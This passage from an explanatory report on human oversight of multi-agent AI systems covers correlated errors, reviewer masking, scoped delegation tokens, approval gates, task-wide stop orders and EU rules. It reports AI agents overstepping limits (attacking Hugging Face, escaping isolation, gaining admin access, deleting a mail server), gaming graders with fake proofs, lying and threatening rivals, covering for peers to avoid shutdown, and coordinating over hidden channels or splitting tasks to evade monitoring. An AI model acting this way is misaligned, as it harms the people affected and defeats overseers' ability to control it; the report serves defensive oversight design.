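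The engineer could send the stop order to both workers, but an agent that started later could still find the unfinished task and resume it, so the order has to apply to the task. The software would mark the conversion as cancelled in the list agents take work from and reject further actions on it from any agent. The cancellation also has to cover subtasks that the workers have handed on, which could otherwise continue under another name.

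### When agents err at the same time

The risk from a group also depends on whether its members make mistakes together. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of overstepping their authority during a job. If their errors are independent, one agent overstepping doesn't make another more likely to, but with perfectly correlated errors, either all of them overstep or none do.

| 100 agents, each with a 1% chance | Independent errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
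|---|---|---|
| Expected oversteps per job | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one overstep in a job | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 overstep in a job | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of 50 jobs in a row without one | Practically zero | 61% |

Testing each agent would find the same 1% error rate whether the agents' errors were independent or perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, the engineer would soon see a single overstep and could learn from it. If they were perfectly correlated, she might well see 50 clean jobs and then have 100 agents overstep at once.

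Correlated errors do harm when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. If a worker and its reviewer each err on 1% of jobs, both err on one job in 10,000 when their errors are independent, but on one in 100 when their errors are perfectly correlated. Correlation helps when a single error is enough to ruin a job, because the same number of errors then falls on far fewer jobs.

When agents run on copies of the same model, their failures appear to be much closer to perfectly correlated than to independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 6,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, both running on the same small Mistral model. The first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

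Some of this could be because the second agent received bad work from the first. But failures were also strongly associated between agents that worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Switching one agent to a different model weakened the association, but using a model from a different company did not reliably weaken it further. When the two models came from different companies, both agents failed on 79% of the missions on which either failed, compared with 90% for two copies of the same model.

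By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is, and that auditors need to measure how the models behave. Measuring behavior seems sensible, since it is uncertain even whether mixing developers helps or hurts.

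More accurate models don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) asked models to read the opening of a cooperative card game and work out which of two hint conventions each player used. When a player's behaviour gave some evidence of the convention, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. Had their errors been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

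Most of the correlation arose because some players were hard for every model to read. A smaller part was specific to each model, and it was larger in the more accurate models. People make correlated errors too. In one set of image labels that Beaumaster and Schrater examined, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. A human reviewer may therefore struggle with the same cases as the agents.

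Misleading information can lead different models to make the same mistake. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models decided how prediction markets should resolve, each with about 82% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 91% accurate, but combining the models improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. The paper attributes this mainly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence that all three received.

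These studies mostly measured wrong answers, so they don't show how strongly agents' oversteps of authority are correlated. Anderson thinks labs underestimate the risk of correlated misbehavior. He argues that when agents share an environment, such as a company's code repository, something in it could trigger them all to misbehave together.

### How correction hides faults

A reviewer that corrects most errors can keep the engineer from noticing that a worker has become less accurate, because she sees only the corrected work. Suppose a worker gets 20% of its work wrong and the reviewer corrects 90% of those errors, so that 98% of the delivered work is right. If the worker's error rate doubles to 40%, 96% of the delivered work is still right.

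Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and builds a formal model around it. The model distinguishes raw competence r, the share of an agent's work that is right before correction, from delivered quality q. If a reviewer checks a fraction k of the work and catches a fraction c of the errors in it,

q = r + (1 − r) × c × k

The masking index is q/r. In the example, it rises from about 1.2 to 1.6 as the worker deteriorates. Azevedo concludes that how much authority an agent gets should depend on r. In his simulations, a policy that used corrected results granted 36% too much authority.

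### Limits on capacity, and chains of agents

The same equation shows how much review a quality target requires:

k ≥ (target − r) / ((1 − r) × c)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the work it checks, reaching 80% accuracy requires checking about 85% of the work. Even checking everything would raise accuracy to only about 84%. To reach 90%, the company would need a better agent or reviewer, or would have to divide the task differently.

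Azevedo also proves a capacity theorem that treats each agent as a noisy communication channel. Review reduces the noise, and a chain of agents can carry no more information than its lowest-capacity agent can. To come close to this limit, people would have to encode long series of tasks with redundancy, as engineers do with radio signals. Companies don't delegate work this way, so the review threshold is the more useful result.

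In a delegation graph, which shows who passes work to whom, an agent's effective skill is its own skill multiplied by the quality of its inputs. The usual way to combine several inputs is to multiply their qualities, but some versions use the worst input or a weighted average. Correcting a fault at one stage therefore protects every later stage, so Azevedo recommends correcting upstream faults first.

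Masking also accumulates along a chain. In a simulated chain of five agents, the masking index rose from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the last, and the five indices multiplied to 38.7. In a simple chain, this product is the delivered quality divided by the quality the chain would have delivered without correction. Calculating back from the model's equations, we find that roughly 77% of the final output was right, compared with about 2% without correction. An engineer who saw only the final figure could not tell how much the chain depended on its reviewers.

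Averages can also hide a shared source of errors. In the simulation, when two workers rely on one upstream agent and a third combines their results, the correlation between their errors lowers average quality by less than 1%. But when the upstream agent fails, the quality of the combined result falls by 29%.

### How the model allocates autonomy and times intervention

For each kind of task, the model chooses an intensity α between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the work that agents may handle under review. It minimises the total of α²/√(r(1 − r)), a measure of the burden of oversight, while requiring the average of α × r to meet the quality target. The solution makes α proportional to

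r × √(r(1 − r))

up to whatever ceiling the company sets for each kind of task. This expression is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. Azevedo's reasoning is that review achieves little when most of the work needs redoing and rarely finds an error when the agent is excellent.

That rule makes sense for allocating review effort but is odd for granting autonomy. The expression is 0.25 for a task the agent gets right half the time, and about 0.10 for one it gets right 99% of the time. Taken literally, the rule means delegating less of the work the agent does almost perfectly. The allocation also counts only uncorrected successes towards the target, while the review threshold counts corrected ones. With an agent that is right 55% of the time and a target of 80%, the allocation problem has no solution, although checking 85% of the work is enough according to the threshold.

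To decide when a human should step in, the model calculates a buffer:

buffer = quality ceiling − target − λH

The buffer is the best quality the system can deliver (the ceiling) minus the target quality and the loss from unpredictability, λH. H measures in bits how unpredictable the agents' choices of routes, tools and timings are, and λ is the quality lost per bit, about 0.02 in the simulations. Dividing the buffer by the rate at which quality drifts downwards gives the expected time before quality falls below the target. Azevedo calculates this for a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items. The ceiling was 0.86, the target 0.75 and the loss from unpredictability about 0.046, which left a buffer of 0.064. Quality drifted down by 0.012 per time unit, so a human should intervene after about 5.3 units.

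An engineer should step in earlier than that. The formula gives the average time for quality to fall below the target, and in the random process it assumes, more than half of runs get there sooner. Azevedo also reports that the formula overestimates the times in his simulations by about 20%.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The formula for chains matched the simulated results to within 0.002 across 28 conditions, and autonomy time fell in proportion to drift almost exactly as predicted. But the simulator uses the same assumptions as the formulas, so these results show that the mathematics is consistent, not that real agents behave this way. Azevedo, an independent researcher, acknowledges that the validation is synthetic and that he did not compare the method with strong alternatives.

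The model assumes that agents fail independently given their inputs and that the reviewer's catch rate never changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' figures suggest how much the independence assumption could matter. Their first agent was right on 60.6% of missions, and their second failed on 37.2% overall. A reviewer that missed errors independently at that 37.2% rate would catch 63% of them and raise quality to 85%. But when the first agent failed, the second also failed 92% of the time. A reviewer that missed 92% of the errors would catch only 8% and raise quality to 64%. This is only an illustration, because the second agent wasn't a dedicated reviewer, which might do better. Still, a company that calculated its review capacity from tests of each agent separately could badly overestimate it.

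Azevedo's agents also don't adapt to the reviewer. A real agent might learn which errors the reviewer misses, and a lenient reviewer might inflate a peer's results to save it from shutdown. The advice to record results before and after correction is still sound, because it doesn't depend on the allocation formula or on independence.

### Who answers for a delegated action

Suppose the lead fails to pass on the engineer's restriction, the test worker presses for the missing rows, and somebody has left the password in a settings file. The conversion worker then opens the live database. Any one of them might have prevented this, though none of them caused it alone.

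In a human organisation, the chain of command usually settles who is responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that teams of agents lack this clarity. The lead agent has authority in name but sees little of the worker agent's reasoning, while the worker controls the action but lacks the wider context. A human operator may then take the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented.

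Incomplete logs can add to the confusion over who is responsible. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a log may record which agent used a tool but not which agent assigned the task. The engineer would find the worker's query in the log but not the lead's omission. Responsibility can be unclear even with one agent. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. When agents trigger each other's actions, there are more owners, users and designers who might be responsible.

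Outside suppliers lengthen the chain further. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies that supply tools for agents can fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act, even though an agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on its tools.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) claims to prove that once people and agents together have enough autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility completely and fairly among them. The proof assumes that no participant can be held responsible for more than it was in a position to know. For example, if the engineer, the lead and the worker could each be held responsible for only 25% of what happened, nobody would be responsible for the remaining 25%. Without that limit the problem disappears, because a rule could make the company answer for everything its agents do. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on individual fault, but it does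 not prove that nobody can be accountable.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "liability firebreaks", which are set points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent can't pay damages, so in practice the organisation running it would have to accept the liability. An agent that stops to ask must wait for an answer, which may leave its peers idle.

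### Records and checks that a lone agent lacks

Working in groups also has advantages for oversight. Agents that share a job have to send each other tasks, questions and results, whereas a lone agent can make a decision without telling anyone. When a lead answers a worker's question itself, the engineer doesn't see the question at the time but can find it in the messages later. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could trace nearly every message they sampled to the action that posted it.

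*AUDITA* (2026) builds on this idea by proposing to combine records of who delegated what with records of what each agent did, so that investigators can trace the causes of a bad outcome. The record has to be nearly complete to be useful. If each handover has an independent 90% chance of appearing in the log, investigators can reconstruct a chain of three handovers only 73% of the time. Messages can also be misleading, and investigators usually read them only after the damage is done.

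Agents can sometimes check each other as the work happens. In the DeepMind study, some agents objected to their peers' cheating. But these checks are weaker when agents tend to make the same mistakes. In Beaumaster and Schrater's card game, an engineer who stepped in only when three copies of Opus 5.5 disagreed would still have missed the 9% of players that all three misread. The share was slightly lower, at 7.5%, for teams that mixed Claude models, even though their members were less accurate on average.

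## Ways to keep human decisions in multi-agent systems

The engineer can't check everything her billing agents do, and extra reviewers running on the same model will miss many of the same mistakes. She can instead choose in advance which decisions must reach her and have the software enforce that choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, is one of the most detailed plans for this. It proposes a framework for how agents could pass both work and authority down a long chain, but reports no experiments. Most other ways to keep humans in charge have also had little testing.

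### Permissions that shrink at each handover

When a lead hands over part of its task, it could hand over its own credentials too, and the worker could then do anything the lead can. Under the delegation plan, the lead instead issues a narrower token that covers only the subtask. In the researchers' example, a token gives access to one project folder, and only for reading. Agents further down the chain can add limits to the token but can't remove any. In symbols,

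P(worker) = P(lead) ∩ R

where P is the set of actions an agent may take and R is the set the subtask needs. However long the chain, no agent can have wider permissions than the one above it.

The software that guards each resource checks the token, which takes almost no time. A worker loses time only when its token is too narrow and it has to ask for a wider one. For sensitive systems, the researchers suggest granting access only when a worker needs it and only for that task, with a human's approval where appropriate.

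A limit in a token still applies even if every agent in the chain paraphrases the task badly. But it doesn't restrict credentials that an agent finds elsewhere. The billing worker that found the live database password in a settings file could log in without presenting its token. The company therefore has to remove stray passwords or make the database accept only tokens.

Giving each worker agent fewer permissions than the lead agent does not limit what the workers can do together. If the lead is allowed to read customer records and send email, and gives each permission to a different worker, the two workers can still leak the records. The company can prevent this by never giving the lead both permissions.

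Existing protocols only partly support keeping decisions with humans. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. Cao and colleagues use code to enforce limits on tool use, but they didn't measure how well those limits prevent unauthorised actions.

### Instructions that carry their origin

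A worker agent with the correct permissions can still use them for an agent that has no authority over its task. In July, an OpenAI agent dropped its doubts about attacking Hugging Face when another agent posted "GO". If the software had marked that message as coming from a peer without authority over the task, the first agent would at least have had a reason to treat it as a suggestion.

The delegation plan has every human and agent sign their messages cryptographically. It also draws on AP2, a payment protocol in which a principal signs a mandate that lets an agent spend money on its behalf. The billing engineer could sign a similar mandate for other actions, such as converting records in the test copy until 6 a.m. The software would then reject any action outside the mandate, regardless of what the agents had told each other.

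In the July incident, one agent received a signed message and apparently didn't verify it, so the software should check signatures instead of leaving this to the agents. The check takes almost no time, but it proves only who sent a message, and a lead agent can sign a distorted instruction. If each task included the engineer's original words alongside the lead's version, a worker or monitor could compare the two.

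Signatures also don't stop the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. For example, the engineer might ask a worker to read a supplier's file that contains hidden instructions. The worker has to carry out her genuine request without following the instructions in the file, which have no authority.

Claude Code already labels a worker agent's report so that the lead agent doesn't treat it as the user's approval. But according to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, A2A, a protocol agents use to find each other and exchange tasks, has no standard place for a chain of signatures. Companies whose agents work as a team would therefore have to agree on their own format.

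### Approval gates for actions that can't be undone

The delegation plan requires agents to get explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible or with serious consequences. Suppose the billing team takes 240 actions per job. In Anthropic's single-agent data, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, the team would make about two requests per job. If every action needed approval and each approval took the engineer 30 seconds, she would spend two hours per job approving them and would probably soon stop reading the requests.

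Two requests can still cause a long delay. If she takes two hours on average to reply and the second request arises only after she has answered the first, the team waits about four hours. The lead can roughly halve this by anticipating the second request and sending both at the start.

Requiring human approval for irreversible actions fails if the agent decides which actions qualify, because it may label a deletion as routine cleanup. A fixed list of these actions in the software is safer, but it will miss some cases. For example, reading a customer record doesn't change the database, but nobody can undo the disclosure if the data leave the company. It often helps to make actions reversible, such as by keeping deleted records for 30 days or holding outgoing invoices for an hour.

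Human reviewers can also fail. To counter approval fatigue, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests letting routine steps proceed without approval and requiring a written justification when uncertainty is high. It also warns that people who see only rare, difficult cases lose the skill to judge them, and suggests giving them some tasks that agents could have done. That would slow the work a little, but their approvals might reflect better judgment.

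### A direct route from worker to human

A gate covers only the actions on its list, but a worker may have a different problem, such as an instruction from the lead that seems to contradict the engineer's. If the worker has a direct route to the engineer, it can send her the question in its own words, along with the task as it received it. She decides, and the lead gets a copy of her answer.

The engineer would receive too many messages if every question went directly to her. In the earlier example of eight workers, 6.4 questions arose per job, but only about 1.5 concerned access or approval. Workers could send her those and let the lead answer the rest. They would have to sort the questions correctly, though, and some that seem factual are also about permission, such as whether closed accounts are part of the job.

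A worker might also not use the route. The delegation researchers suggest that agents may be reluctant to question a request because training encourages them to follow instructions and please whoever gives them. They compare this with aviation, where junior crew members sometimes don't challenge a captain's mistake.

Someone also needs to monitor the route, and no one monitored the DeepMind agents' complaint tool. A monitored route would plausibly help, but no published experiment appears to have measured its benefit.

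### Stop orders that cover the whole task

A stop order has to apply to the whole task, not just to one worker, so the software should cancel every token issued for that task, including those that workers have passed on. The delegation plan includes this kind of revocation, along with automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel tokens when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour.

But the same plan lets agents agree on a backup agent that takes over if the first one misses a deadline. A stopped agent will miss its deadline, so the backup could restart the work the engineer has just cancelled. The software has to cancel the backup agreement too.

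Stopping everything also interrupts workers that were running correctly and may leave records half converted. If agents save their progress regularly, as the researchers suggest for other reasons, the engineer can restart from the last good version and lose less work.

Without suitable tools, people can take hours to stop AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a security alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff only began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator-level access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of task.

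A stop order should also close the place where the agents were communicating, since OpenAI's agents set up a new message board within three days of losing the first.

### Records of the whole group

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then gave them to other Claude agents. Anderson reports that this got past Anthropic's monitoring, and he cites research in which monitoring each agent's actions separately failed against such attacks.

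A group-level record collects every delegation, message and action from one task, so a person or monitoring model can read them in sequence. Logging alone adds almost no delay, but it doesn't block any actions. Requiring a monitor to approve actions before they happen can prevent some harm, but every agent has to wait for approval.

For long chains, the delegation plan has each agent check the one below it and pass a signed report upwards. The first agent then judges whether its own delegate checks carefully, without inspecting every agent further down. This could save a lot of work, but it relies on honest reports. Kahn describes evidence that a managing agent may misjudge another agent if a bad review would lead to that agent's shutdown. The software should therefore record agents' actions itself and use their reports only as a supplement.

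Anderson recommends running a monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family, though the monitor and agents may still share some errors.

### A design for the billing team

The table combines these arrangements for the overnight tax update. The engineer signs the task before she leaves, and no agent in the team can send data outside the company.

| Action | Who decides | If no human answers |
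|---|---|---|
| Edit a separate copy of the billing code | Tax worker | Work continues |
| Convert clear cases in the test database | Conversion worker | Work continues |
| Run tests and report faults | Test worker | Work continues |
| Settle a reversible technical choice, such as the format of test files | Lead, which records its reason | Work continues, and the engineer can change it later |
| Decide what to do with records the task doesn't cover | Engineer | The worker sets them aside |
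| Read the live database | Engineer, who can grant access for an hour | Access stays blocked |
| Put new code into use or send invoices | Engineer | The action stays blocked |
| Delete the only copy of a record | Engineer and a second employee | The action stays blocked |
| Stop the task | Engineer, a colleague on call, or an automatic monitor after a severe alert | The monitor can stop the task by itself |
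| Restart a stopped task | Engineer | The task stays stopped |

Suppose the conversion worker finds that 400 of 20,000 accounts have no tax code and that some rows are missing. It asks the engineer about both problems and converts the other 19,600 accounts while it waits. The test worker can start on those. When the test worker asks the tax worker to change how amounts are rounded, the tax worker treats the request as a suggestion. If the tax rule calls for the change, the tax worker makes it. If the rule doesn't settle the matter, the tax worker asks the engineer, because rounding affects what customers pay.

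In the morning, the engineer finds 98% of the accounts converted and two questions waiting. She can decide how the worker should treat the 400 accounts and whether it needs the live database. If she hadn't replied for three days, the agents would have gained no authority in the meantime. A time limit can let a worker set something aside, move on to other work or ask another authorised person, but the worker should never treat the lack of a reply as permission.

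The system could still lose a night of work under this design. If the missing rows contained the tax rates for every account, all the workers would soon be idle, even if the lead knew where to find the rows. The company would have to accept that delay or have someone on call who can grant access. In this version, the colleague on call can only stop the task, which requires knowing less about it than granting access would.

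The lead has enough authority to keep the team moving, but the workers are graded by tests, not by the lead, and a person checks a sample of the converted records. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with clearly defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The design therefore has the workers pass each other files and fault reports, so they don't have to negotiate who is in charge.

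### Open channels or isolation

The billing workers need to communicate because they share a job. Researchers disagree about how much communication to allow in larger groups, where agents may share little more than a library or a message board.

The DeepMind cheating study favours openness and calls for "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels", as quoted in The Indian Express. It argues that fixing the grader's faults one by one isn't enough, because agents can find new ones faster. According to The Next Web, the study draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, and treats the agents' proof library as such a resource.

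They want to give agents two of the institutions Ostrom found in successful communities. The first is graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. For example, an agent might first lose credit for a fake proof, then its right to post in the library, and finally its place in the group. The second is collective-choice rules, which let those who must follow the rules help write them. Clark notes that the agents in the study had no means of enforcing rules.

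The main evidence for openness is that agents in the study detected the fraud because they could read each other's proofs. Denying agents a channel also doesn't reliably stop them from communicating. Agents at OpenAI, for example, improvised message boards. Anderson describes similar behavior in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

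However, all the agents in the DeepMind study had official channels, so the study can't show whether such channels make hidden ones less likely. OpenAI believes that its agents' habit of improvising channels developed from training with an official one. Training agents to use permitted communication may therefore encourage forbidden communication, at least when they don't learn the limits of what is permitted.

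The argument for isolating agents is that they quickly pass on harmful discoveries, as they did with the fake proofs. In July, OpenAI's agents used the message board to pool discoveries and computing power from separate tests, which OpenAI believes made them far more capable than any one of them alone. Those agents were meant to be isolated, but a shared software service was enough to connect them, so isolation works only if agents can't use anything they share to send messages.

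Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce. This finding favours open channels, though Anderson suspects that the ideas that would spread in a real group may be hard to reproduce in experiments.

The institutions the researchers propose are even less certain. Nobody has yet run the same group with and without graduated sanctions. Some agents in the study started cheating once they concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff, so a visible penalty might well have deterred them. Letting agents help write the rules is riskier. The July agents also made their own rules, which helped them attack another company. Agents could usefully propose rules, but a human should have to approve them.

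The two sides are easier to reconcile if we distinguish agents that share a task from agents that only share a system. Agents working on the same task need a channel that people can read, while agents with unrelated tasks rarely have a good reason to communicate.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's changes focus mainly on isolation and monitoring. Its technical report describes tighter limits on which networks its research systems can reach. Code from high-risk tests must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect access to the internet. The second layer matters because the July agents escaped through a weakness in a single shared service.

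OpenAI now also requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of its newer Astra, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The response could therefore take up to an hour, which would have been too slow in the DeepMind study, where the agents used up every remaining problem in 27 minutes. An hour would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents first looked at the company's internal data about eleven and a half hours before they ran their first command on its servers.

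OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if the staff on call don't answer. The July agents took the lack of an answer as permission to go ahead, but this system would stop the work instead. We will lose some test results to unnecessary stops, but that seems acceptable in a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause, isolate or restart a system. The leaders who handled the security incident in early July didn't know about the message board that an internal team had noticed in late May. These rules would probably have led to an earlier response.

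So far, these are mostly OpenAI's own descriptions of work in progress. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, its Auto-review agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself. METR (2026) states that the outside investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies, so it can't confirm whether they work.

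### Training agents not to defer to a group

Agents may still comply with unauthorised requests, so OpenAI is also changing how it trains them. Its graders will assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the impossible tasks that led the July agents to look for help.

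OpenAI is also building training exercises in which agents have to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original task when they meet persuasive peers or exposed credentials. It hasn't yet published results showing whether this makes agents defer less to groups.

Anderson warns that agents trained to resist others' influence may hold their goals more tightly and become harder to correct. He gives the example of Claude, which Anthropic trained to withstand hostile agents and also gave business-specific training. In the Vending Bench Arena simulation, Claude then lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic blamed both kinds of training, so the case doesn't show how much the training against hostile agents contributed.

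A better exercise would teach the agent to respond to a request according to who sent it. The same message could come from the principal in one run, the lead in another and an unknown agent in a third. Some unknown agents should make useful suggestions, or the agent may learn to ignore all of them. For example, a billing worker that had learned to distrust every peer might ignore the test worker's report of a real fault.

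If developers penalise agents in training for misconduct that a monitor detects, the agents may learn to hide it. Anderson therefore expects that adding another grader would not solve the problem, and that agents might even develop coded messages. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the results.

### What current rules require

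European law deals more directly with overseeing single systems than groups of them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

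A team of agents that updates billing software would probably not count as high-risk. If a company used a similar team to assess loan applications, Article 14 would apply, but the article doesn't mention groups of agents. A sensible reading is that a person must be able to stop the whole team, since stopping one agent wouldn't stop the assessment.

Developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) call the code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. They consider it only a start and want agents to have unique identifiers, as ships do, along with public registries and central reporting of incidents. They also expect European standards to replace the code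 by 2027. Because the code is for model developers, it doesn't specify which decisions the billing company's engineer must make.

Singapore's government first published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations that build or deploy agents to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to define the points at which a human has to approve the agent's actions.
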